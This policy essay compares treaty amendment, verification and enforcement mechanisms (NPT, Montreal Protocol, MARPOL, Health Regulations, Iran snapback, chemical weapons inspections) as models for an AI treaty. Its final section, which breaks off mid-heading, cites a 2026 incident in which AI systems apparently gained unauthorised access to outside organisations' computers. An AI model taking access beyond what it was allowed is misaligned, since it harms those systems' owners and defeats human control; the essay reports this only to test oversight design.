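When governments agree that an AI body needs stronger powers, they usually have to amend its treaty before it can use them, and the amendment can take longer than the debate that led to it. Some treaties have faster amendment procedures that drafters could copy, but governments designed most of these for technical details, which are much less sensitive than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

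### Why ordinary amendment is slow

To amend a treaty, governments ordinarily adopt a text at a conference. Each then ratifies it at home, which often requires a vote in parliament. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, but normally only for those states.

Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes amendment especially hard. More than half of the parties must approve an amendment, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party with a seat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The same combination of states must then ratify it. The treaty has 191 parties, so an amendment needs at least 96 ratifications, and the parliament of a single nuclear power or Board member can block it for everyone. An amendment that takes effect binds only the parties that have ratified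 it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

Amendments can also fail without much opposition. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, oversees SOLAS, a convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Conventions of that period usually required acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, so as more states joined, amending a convention could take more acceptances than bringing it into force had. The legal database i-law still lists a 1971 amendment on oil tankers as "not yet in force" (i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments*), although a newer convention has largely replaced the treaty it would amend.

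### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to assess these limits at least every four years, with the help of expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. They can then change the limits through a fast procedure called an adjustment, which Article 2(9) sets out (UNEP's *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme):

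1. The secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party six months after formal notice of it, unless the decision sets another date.

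No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, and a country that voted against it can't opt out. In December 1995 the parties changed a figure in the formula that caps the use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants. The whole legal text replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight" (UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The parties adopted the change on 7 December, and it took effect for all of them eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

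The double majority prevents one bloc from imposing limits on the other. Suppose 100 of 110 developing countries and 15 of 40 developed countries vote in favour of a proposal. It has 77% of the votes but fails because most developed countries oppose it. The original rule required the states in favour to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers more influence. The parties replaced that rule with the double majority in an amendment agreed in London in 1990.

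The link to science is a good model for AI, but it does not oblige the parties to act. Under Article 2(9), they "may decide" on adjustments after an assessment. An AI treaty could require a vote within a fixed time after each assessment.

### The limit that the Kigali Amendment exposed

Industry replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the planet. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, and Article 2(10) allows the parties to add a substance only by amendment. Governments therefore had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted on 15 October 2016.

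The parties made the Kigali Amendment as quick as an amendment can reasonably be. It needed only 20 ratifications to take effect on 1 January 2019, under the clause quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*, and it met that date. But only 65 of the 197 parties had ratified by then, and the United States and China, the largest producers and consumers of HFCs, had not (Cooling Post's *Global HFC phase-down enters into force*). Both have since joined. Others are still joining one at a time. Madagascar ratified in August 2026 and became bound by the amendment 90 days later (International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026)). By November 2026, ten years after adoption, 176 of 198 parties had ratified (allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026)).

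That is a success for a climate agreement, since every country that joins reduces the warming a little. An AI amendment that took effect without the United States and China would achieve far less. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend having a text ready before a crisis, which would save time on drafting but not on ratification.

Kigali also made later changes easier. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid much of the delay by listing broad categories from the start, including some that nobody plans to regulate yet.

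### Tacit acceptance at sea

After the failures of the 1960s, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) began treating a government's silence as acceptance of a change. Under this procedure, called **tacit acceptance**, the change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object beforehand.

Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, an adopted amendment takes effect unless enough states object. Two-thirds of the parties voting must first adopt it, and states then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if the objectors make up a third of the parties or own half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, according to the IMO, it takes effect six months later for all parties except those that objected.

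The annex on air pollution has 108 parties. Suppose 40 of them accept an amendment in writing, five object and 63 never reply. If the amendment needed written acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, or 72, it would fail. Under tacit acceptance, the same responses would make it binding on 103 states, because blocking it would take 36 objections.

The change worked, and amendments to IMO's conventions now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. States have used the procedure for about fifty years. The 1974 version of SOLAS gives states two years to object by default, though IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one year.

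### The Health Regulations and the states that said no

The International Health Regulations use a similar rule with no blocking minority. After a notice period, changes to the Regulations automatically bind every party that has not rejected them or entered a reservation, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024). By contrast, a convention adopted at the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, binds only the states that ratify it.

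The Assembly adopted the latest amendments, which added the "pandemic emergency" tier, by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General formally notified states on 19 September, and they then had ten months to object. The amendments took effect twelve months after the notification, on 19 September 2025, and bound around 180 of the 196 parties less than 16 months after adoption. By comparison, the Kigali Amendment had bound 65 states 26 months after its adoption.

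Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly a fear that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The other seven said they needed approval at home first. Germany's diplomats wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the amendments while its legislative process was still under way.

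An earlier attempt to speed up the procedure probably contributed to this. In 2022 states cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10, and the time before it takes effect from 24 months to 12. Ten months is too short for some parliaments, so several governments that may well support the 2024 amendments had to reject them for the time being. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 change and kept the longer deadlines, so the 2024 amendments could not bind them before September 2026. Different versions of the Regulations therefore apply to different countries, and it is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that rejected the clause creating it.

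### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Votes needed to adopt | When it takes effect | Right to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT amendment | Majority of all parties, including every nuclear power and every party on the IAEA Board | When the same combination of states has ratified | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | 6 months after formal notice | None |
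| Montreal Protocol amendment | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting | After enough ratifications (20 for Kigali) | Yes, by not ratifying |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of the parties voting | At least 16 months after adoption, unless a third of parties or half of world tonnage objects in the first 10 | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Health Regulations amendment | Simple majority of those voting (consensus in 2024) | 12 months after formal notice | Yes, by rejecting it or entering a reservation within 10 months |

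The Montreal adjustment is the only one of the five that can bind a state against its will, and it also covers the narrowest range of subjects. States seem willing to give up their right to refuse only when they know roughly what they might have to accept.

### Numbers, items and powers

An AI treaty might need three kinds of change. The first changes a number, for example by lowering a reporting threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. The second extends the treaty to something new, such as models trained by distillation or the compute a model uses after training. The third creates a new power, such as the right of inspectors to enter data centres.

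Fast procedures work well for changing numbers, but treaties differ on whether they can be used to add items. The Montreal Protocol requires a full amendment to add a new substance, whereas MARPOL's parties can use tacit acceptance to add items such as a new zone in the north-east Atlantic where ships must meet stricter emission limits.

Giving an institution new powers is much harder. Tacit acceptance applies to IMO's technical conventions but not to the convention that set it up. In 1991 its members agreed to write an existing committee, which deals with paperwork at ports, into that founding convention. The change gave nobody the power to inspect anything, but it still needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and took effect in December 2008, 17 years later (i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*).

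Governments recently tried to use tacit acceptance for a more ambitious measure, the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits and put much of the money into a new fund managed by IMO. A committee approved the text in April 2025 as an amendment to MARPOL. When the committee met that October to adopt it, the United States asked to switch to explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties would have to confirm the amendment in writing. American delegates said that supporters were using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal", according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Brazil answered that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China had voted for the framework on the Tuesday but seemed to favour explicit acceptance the next day.

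The committee never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and delegates voted 57 to 49 to delay for a year (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*). The next round of talks ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026)). The outline weakens the earlier plan, and the measures can't take effect before 2029, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

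Opponents had a reasonable point about scope. BIMCO, an association of shipowners that supports tacit acceptance, conceded that the framework is more than a small adjustment and unlike what MARPOL normally contains (BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025)). IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could choose to include it. By late 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments fell outside the annex (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)).

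Tacit acceptance didn't help the framework's supporters, because the acceptance period starts only after adoption and the framework was never adopted. The attempt also put the procedure at risk, because if the committee had switched to explicit acceptance, opponents of later amendments would have had a precedent. Three routine amendments bundled with the framework, including the one on the Atlantic zone, were also held up. An AI treaty should keep routine updates to thresholds in separate proposals, so that a dispute over a new power can't delay them.

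The Health Regulations are at most a weak exception. Their 2024 amendments created a new level of alert and a new committee without ratification, but neither can compel a government to do much. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, conclude that states can agree on matters that are not too contentious, provided they don't have to submit to strict accountability or enforcement. Eleven states rejected the amendments, and many more probably would have if the amendments had let WHO send inspectors into laboratories.

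### Dormant powers

If states can't create verification or enforcement powers quickly, they can include them in the original treaty as **dormant powers**, which the treaty grants in full but nobody may use until an agreed trigger is met. Parliaments approve these powers when they ratify the treaty, so using them later requires no amendment.

Suppose a treaty takes effect in 2028. One article gives inspectors the right to enter large data centres, and another bars them from using that right until a trigger is met. Governments also pass their national laws on entry in 2028. If the trigger is met in 2030, the secretariat notifies the parties and inspections can begin on the date the treaty sets, perhaps 14 days later. By contrast, a treaty that has been drafted in advance but not signed binds nobody until governments sign and ratify it.

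Even the fast amendment procedures are slow compared with AI progress, which is a strong argument for this design. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost fivefold in the eight months that the 1995 ozone adjustment took, and about 22-fold in MARPOL's 16 months.

The drafters would have to describe the power precisely. Some states objected to the Net-Zero Framework because it left important future rules to the IMO's secretariat without enough controls (King & Spalding, *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*). A clause allowing "appropriate inspections" would face the same objection. The treaty should specify which sites inspectors may enter, what they may examine, how they must protect trade secrets and when the power becomes dormant again.

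Numbers and lists belong in an annex that states can update quickly. The main text could give inspectors access to "registered data centres", for example, while the annex sets the number of chips that makes registration compulsory. In urgent cases, states could let the head of a technical body change a limit temporarily, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Dormant powers have two serious drawbacks. They move the hardest negotiation to the beginning, when governments have the least evidence that they need inspectors. Insisting on them then could drive away the treaty's most important members. The powers may also be out of date by the time they are needed. If developers learn to train dangerous models on small amounts of scattered hardware, a right to enter large data centres will be of little use, and broadening that right would probably require an ordinary amendment.

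### Consent given in advance

Fast procedures and dormant powers both face the objection that they bind states to things their parliaments have not considered. The US Congress authorised American membership of WHO in 1948. If the US government had not rejected the 2024 health amendments, they would have bound the country 77 years later without a vote in Congress. Some members of Congress had worried that proposed changes would encroach on American sovereignty.

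The usual reply is that the state consented to the procedure when it joined. That is correct in law, but it gives little reassurance to a government elected twenty years later. The reply is more convincing for a dormant power than for a rule that lets other states write new text, because parliament will have read the text of the power and its trigger. But parliament can't know whether circumstances will look the same when the trigger is met.

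Treaties include safeguards to make advance consent easier to accept, but some of these safeguards suit AI badly, most clearly the right to opt out. Eleven rejections did not stop the Health Regulations from working for everyone else. In shipping, officials can inspect foreign vessels in their own ports, so ships still face the rules abroad even if their own government has opted out. An AI developer, however, can train a model entirely within its own country, without facing such inspections abroad. If the state with the most dangerous laboratory could opt out of inspection after the trigger was met, the inspection power would not cover the laboratory where states needed it most.

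Voting rules are another safeguard, and drafters should test them against real countries. They could copy the Montreal Protocol by requiring a majority of the states with leading AI developers and a majority of the rest. But if the first group contains only the United States and China, a majority means both, so each has a veto. Adapting IMO's tonnage rule to count computing capacity would create a similar problem. The United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, according to research cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, so it could block any change alone. The United States may refuse to join without such a veto. If so, a veto over amendments would be much less harmful than a veto over the use of powers already in the treaty.

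Limits on the size of a change would reassure governments with fewer drawbacks. For instance, states could use the fast procedure to halve or double a compute threshold, but require an ordinary amendment for anything larger. They could also give a government extra time if its parliament has to vote. The Health Regulations already let states that accept an amendment take up to a year longer to adjust their laws, and France used this in 2025. Allowing extra time for parliamentary approval too, with a firm deadline, would have spared Germany and others from formally rejecting amendments they may later accept.

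A state that objects to everything can still leave the treaty. Drafters shouldn't try to prevent that, but they can require advance notice. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice and the NPT three months. If inspections begin 14 days after the trigger is met and withdrawal takes a year, a government can't avoid the first inspection by giving notice when it sees the trigger approaching.

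## Moving from verification to enforcement: lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

Inspectors can find that a state has broken its commitments, but only governments can decide whether to punish it. The outcome often depends on what happens by default if governments disagree. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure a breach in kilograms, yet a single veto can stop the UN Security Council from imposing a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were designed to avoid this kind of obstruction by letting action go ahead unless enough states voted to stop it.

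### Measuring a breach in kilograms

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a unit called a **significant quantity**. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

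The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

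The IAEA bases these goals on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the secret facilities it needs and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The lead-time rule for AI uses similar reasoning.

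The numbers are less strict than they look. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% would also amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

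### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

No penalty follows automatically when 8 kg goes missing. The significant quantity tells inspectors what to look for, and the rest of the process depends on people's decisions:

1. Inspectors ask the state to explain the discrepancy, which may be an accounting mistake.
2. If the answer is inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits.
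3. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states, which can tell the state to cooperate without delay.
4. The Board can find the state in non-compliance by a majority vote.
5. The Board reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto.

Verification can fail to lead to enforcement, as it did with North Korea. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites that might have revealed how much plutonium the country had produced. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

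The process initially went further with Iran. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, and several rounds of sanctions followed when it didn't, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

The second referral took much longer and achieved less. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto new sanctions in the Council, so sanctions are unlikely. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline, so the Board could wait 15 months.

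Iran denies any breach. It blames its refusal to admit inspectors on the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Damage could well make some buildings dangerous, but it doesn't explain why Iran has refused to give the IAEA updated reports on its material. The Board's original finding also came before the attacks.

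### Iraq and the limits of declared material

Iraq exposed a different weakness, which is that inspectors can measure declared material accurately and still miss a secret programme. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years.

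In response, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on matters such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared work.

The Protocol is a separate agreement that each state may refuse. In 2024 the IAEA had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force with 182 states, of which 137 also had the Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded for 75 of those 137 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

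Thirty-three years after the discovery in Iraq, a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards still had not accepted the remedy. An AI treaty should therefore include from the start the right to look for undeclared data centres. If states add it later as an option, those with something to hide can decline.

### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, the Security Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. So the negotiators agreed on a **snapback**, a clause that restores suspended sanctions unless the deciding body votes to keep them suspended.

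Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) and the text of resolution 2231, published by the United Nations, set out the steps:

1. A participant in the deal that believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance" can take the dispute to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
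4. The Council votes on it within the 30 days. To pass, it needs nine votes and no veto.
5. If it doesn't pass, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The wording of the resolution in step 3 reverses the effect of the veto. Russia could block a proposal to punish Iran, but here the proposal is to keep sanctions lifted, so a Russian veto would help bring them back. Abstentions also count against Iran, because the resolution needs nine positive votes.

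Resolution 2231 had some protection against mistakes. The state that started the process could stop it by telling the Council that Iran had resolved the problem. Companies did not face retroactive penalties for business the deal had allowed. The power to start the process would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day.

### What happened in 2025

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to use its snapback provision to reimpose UN sanctions in August 2020. Most Security Council members dismissed the attempt because they no longer considered the United States a participant. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) notes that the deal had no withdrawal clause and that the resolution endorsing it did not specify what would happen if a participant stopped meeting its own commitments. An AI treaty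 should state whether a government that has left or broken the treaty can still start enforcement.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the process on 28 August 2025. They told the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They offered to extend the deal if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

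The 30-day clock prompted some diplomacy. Iran and the IAEA agreed in early September on how to resume cooperation, but the agreement set no deadlines, and the E3 did not consider it enough. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025).

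Six earlier resolutions came back into force. They prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, restrict its arms trade, finance and shipping, and freeze the assets of listed people and organisations. The snapback also restored a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to monitor violations.

Iran, Russia and China reject all of this. They say that the E3 broke their own commitments under the deal and did not properly complete the dispute procedure, and that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The E3 reply that they activated the dispute procedure in January 2020 and followed the resolution "to the letter". The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out both positions.

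The E3 have the better case on the text. Paragraph 11 requires a notification from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance. It doesn't require the joint commission to agree, and paragraph 10 only encourages states to use the dispute procedure first. The UN secretariat notified governments that the sanctions applied again, and a UN official later told the Council the same. But the resolution gave nobody the authority to settle whether a state had used the clause properly, so Russia and China have been able to keep disputing the E3's use of it.

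### How matters stand now

The UN sanctions on Iran remain in force, but the UN has no working system to monitor them. Council members must approve the expert panel by consensus, and for a year they could not agree (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members had voted for it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

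The two countries also refuse to recognise the restored sanctions committee, and this has blocked its work (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The United States wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions instead (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

Inspectors are in a worse position than before the snapback clause existed. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA was still asking Iran for access to key sites that inspectors had not entered since June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can verify where the stock is. Iran's president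 says the country will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

The snapback cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, because Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks of June 2025, two months before the E3 acted, and a second war began in February 2026. But the sanctions have not restored access.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar default to inspection. Any party can request a **challenge inspection** of any site in another party's territory, whether or not that site has been declared. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the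 Convention's scope. Neither the country requesting the inspection nor the country to be inspected can vote.

Suppose both countries sit on the Executive Council and the other 39 members vote 27 to 12 against the inspection. The inspection still goes ahead, because 27 votes are not enough to stop it. If it needed a majority in favour, it would fail.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and has up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. While they wait, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site. Under rules on "managed access", the state may protect secrets by covering equipment, removing sensitive papers and logging off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

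No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly, and may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it removed the evidence before they got access, which can take five days. It may also demand an inspection in return.

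Governments have had less confrontational options too. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help identifying the poison, which did not require access to a Russian site. The OPCW also sent a fact-finding mission to Syria, and in 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. The longer states go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will seem. The rule makes an inspection hard to stop once requested, but a single government must make the difficult decision to request it. An AI treaty could avoid this by having an indicator start the process, or by letting the technical staff request an inspection.

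### Three default rules

The nuclear and chemical cases provide examples of all three basic rules.

| Default rule | Example | Power of one opponent | If states cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needs a majority | IAEA Board's referral of Iran | Can be outvoted | Nothing happens |
| Action needs consensus | Appointment of the Iran expert panel | Can block it | Nothing happens |
| Action proceeds unless stopped | Snapback, challenge inspection | Cannot stop it alone | Action goes ahead |

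New Security Council sanctions fall between the first two rules, because they need nine votes but any of five countries can veto them. The vote of 19 September 2025 shows how much the default matters. Nine members opposed sanctions relief, which would have been just enough votes to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed them. The snapback restored sanctions that the same 15 governments would not have imposed by an ordinary vote.

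Majority voting suits findings of fact, since the accused state and its allies should not be able to block them. Consensus is a reasonable rule for adopting new obligations but a poor one for appointing the people who monitor existing ones. Letting action proceed unless states stop it works best for steps that they have defined precisely in advance and can reverse, such as an inspection. It is riskier for sanctions, because a false accusation could do serious damage before anyone corrects it. The OPCW at least has 12 hours to reject an abusive inspection request, whereas the snapback depended on what one participant believed. An AI treaty could require a majority to find a breach, then let an agreed penalty follow unless a large majority stops it.

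### Do automatic clauses defeat vetoes?

Russia and China tried to stop the snapback from restoring sanctions, but they could not veto it. They could still block the expert panel, because the negotiators made the return of sanctions automatic but left the appointment of monitors to consensus. If the resolution had let the UN Secretary-General appoint the panel unless the Council voted against the names, Russia and China would have found it much harder to leave the seats empty.

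Better drafting would not have made Iran open its bombed sites, or made Russia and China carry out sanctions they consider void. A default rule changes who has to win a vote, but inspectors still need the state to let them in, and sanctions still only work if governments tell their banks, ports and companies to apply them. A state may also retaliate. Iran said in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, and in 2025 its officials warned that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

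The legal decision still gives willing governments a common basis for action and obliges reluctant ones to defend their refusal. It also helped that the snapback only restored sanctions the Council had agreed to before 2015. No AI sanctions exist to restore, so states would have to write the penalties into the treaty and suspend them from the first day, as they could with dormant inspection powers.

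### What differs for AI

Plutonium can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can add up what enters a plant, subtract what leaves and check the result against what is there. This method doesn't work for model weights, because someone can copy them without removing the original. An inspector who finds the original file in place learns nothing about copies. The method doesn't work for training compute either, because using compute leaves no material to measure.

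Chips are the closest substitute for nuclear material, since inspectors can count them. At the speed that Scher and colleagues give for H100 chips, 1,000 missing chips would take about 12 days to reach their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and 100 would take about four months. A treaty could use these times as the IAEA uses conversion times, and require inspectors to detect the loss of 1,000 chips within, say, a week. The 1,000-chip threshold would need regular revision as chips and algorithms improve.

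Managed access would also need different rules. Chemical inspectors can take samples while a site's computers are off, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. Watching vehicles at the gate would not stop an engineer from deleting records over the network, so the duty to preserve records has to begin as soon as the state receives notice of an inspection.

Most leading AI developers are private companies, while IAEA safeguards agreements bind governments. If a company secretly exceeds a training limit, its government may not have known. Treating this immediately as a breach by the state would be unfair, but if only the company were responsible, governments could avoid responsibility by blaming their companies. A treaty could give the home government 14 days to stop the activity and open the site to inspectors. If it failed to do so, the state itself would be in breach.

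Referral to the Security Council would achieve little, because the United States and China both have a veto. The usual alternative is for other parties to suspend their obligations in response to a breach. No state can veto this, but in AI it could restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

States could instead apply the snapback's logic to benefits. Export licences for advanced chips could lapse every six months unless inspectors confirmed that the buyer's country had kept to the treaty. A government that shut inspectors out would lose its supply without a vote at the UN. This would put real pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones. Its effect on China would shrink as Chinese factories improved.

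## Drafting a trigger and testing it on the 2026 Hugging Face incident

A trigger clause has to settle nine things. If drafters leave one out, someone will have to decide it during the emergency, probably in a hurry and with a government objecting.

| Element | What the drafter decides | A sign that the wording is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What people will observe | Two honest observers would count different things |
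| Threshold | How much of it is enough | It has no unit or time period |
| Source of evidence | Whose reports count | Only the accused developer can supply them |
| Who decides | Who rules that the threshold has been passed | "The parties" |
| Deadline | How long they have, and from when | The clock starts when somebody finishes an assessment |
| Default rule | What happens if they don't decide | The clause is silent |
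| Consequence | What begins, where and with which powers | "Appropriate measures" |
| Conditions for standing down | What ends it, and who confirms that | "When the risk has passed" |
| Date of review | When the parties re-examine the wording | "Periodically" |

### Ending what the trigger starts

A developer has less reason to fix a fault if nothing it does can end the inspection. Negotiators can easily neglect the conditions for ending an inspection, because they concentrate on getting inspectors in.

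OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two such conditions that the company set itself after the incident used as a test case below. After the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This condition is usable because it specifies what triggers the pause, who must act and how long they have. The company also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, until it has "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI can judge that for itself, but the parties to a treaty would argue about how much evidence is enough.

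A treaty could end an inspection when inspectors confirm that the alarm was false, or that the developer has fixed the fault and it has not come back. The second condition requires a long enough period without the fault. If an unfixed fault reappears at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that it doesn't appear for 30 days is e^(−1), or 37%. For 90 days it is e^(−3), or 5%. The system has to be running during that time, since the fault can't reappear while the model is switched off.

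Inspections should expire after a fixed period unless the council renews them, but days on which the developer refuses access shouldn't count toward that period. Otherwise a developer could refuse access until the inspections expired.

### Three versions of one clause

Suppose a treaty was in force in May 2026 and the United States had joined it. The treaty has a council of governments, a secretariat and trained inspectors with a dormant right of entry. These three clauses are illustrations and don't come from a real treaty or proposal.

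**Illustration A: vague**

> If an AI system poses a serious risk to international security, the Council shall begin inspections without undue delay.

**Illustration B: quantified**

> Inspectors shall enter a developer's premises 14 days after its AI systems gain unauthorised access to the computers of three or more outside organisations within 30 days.

**Illustration C: hybrid**

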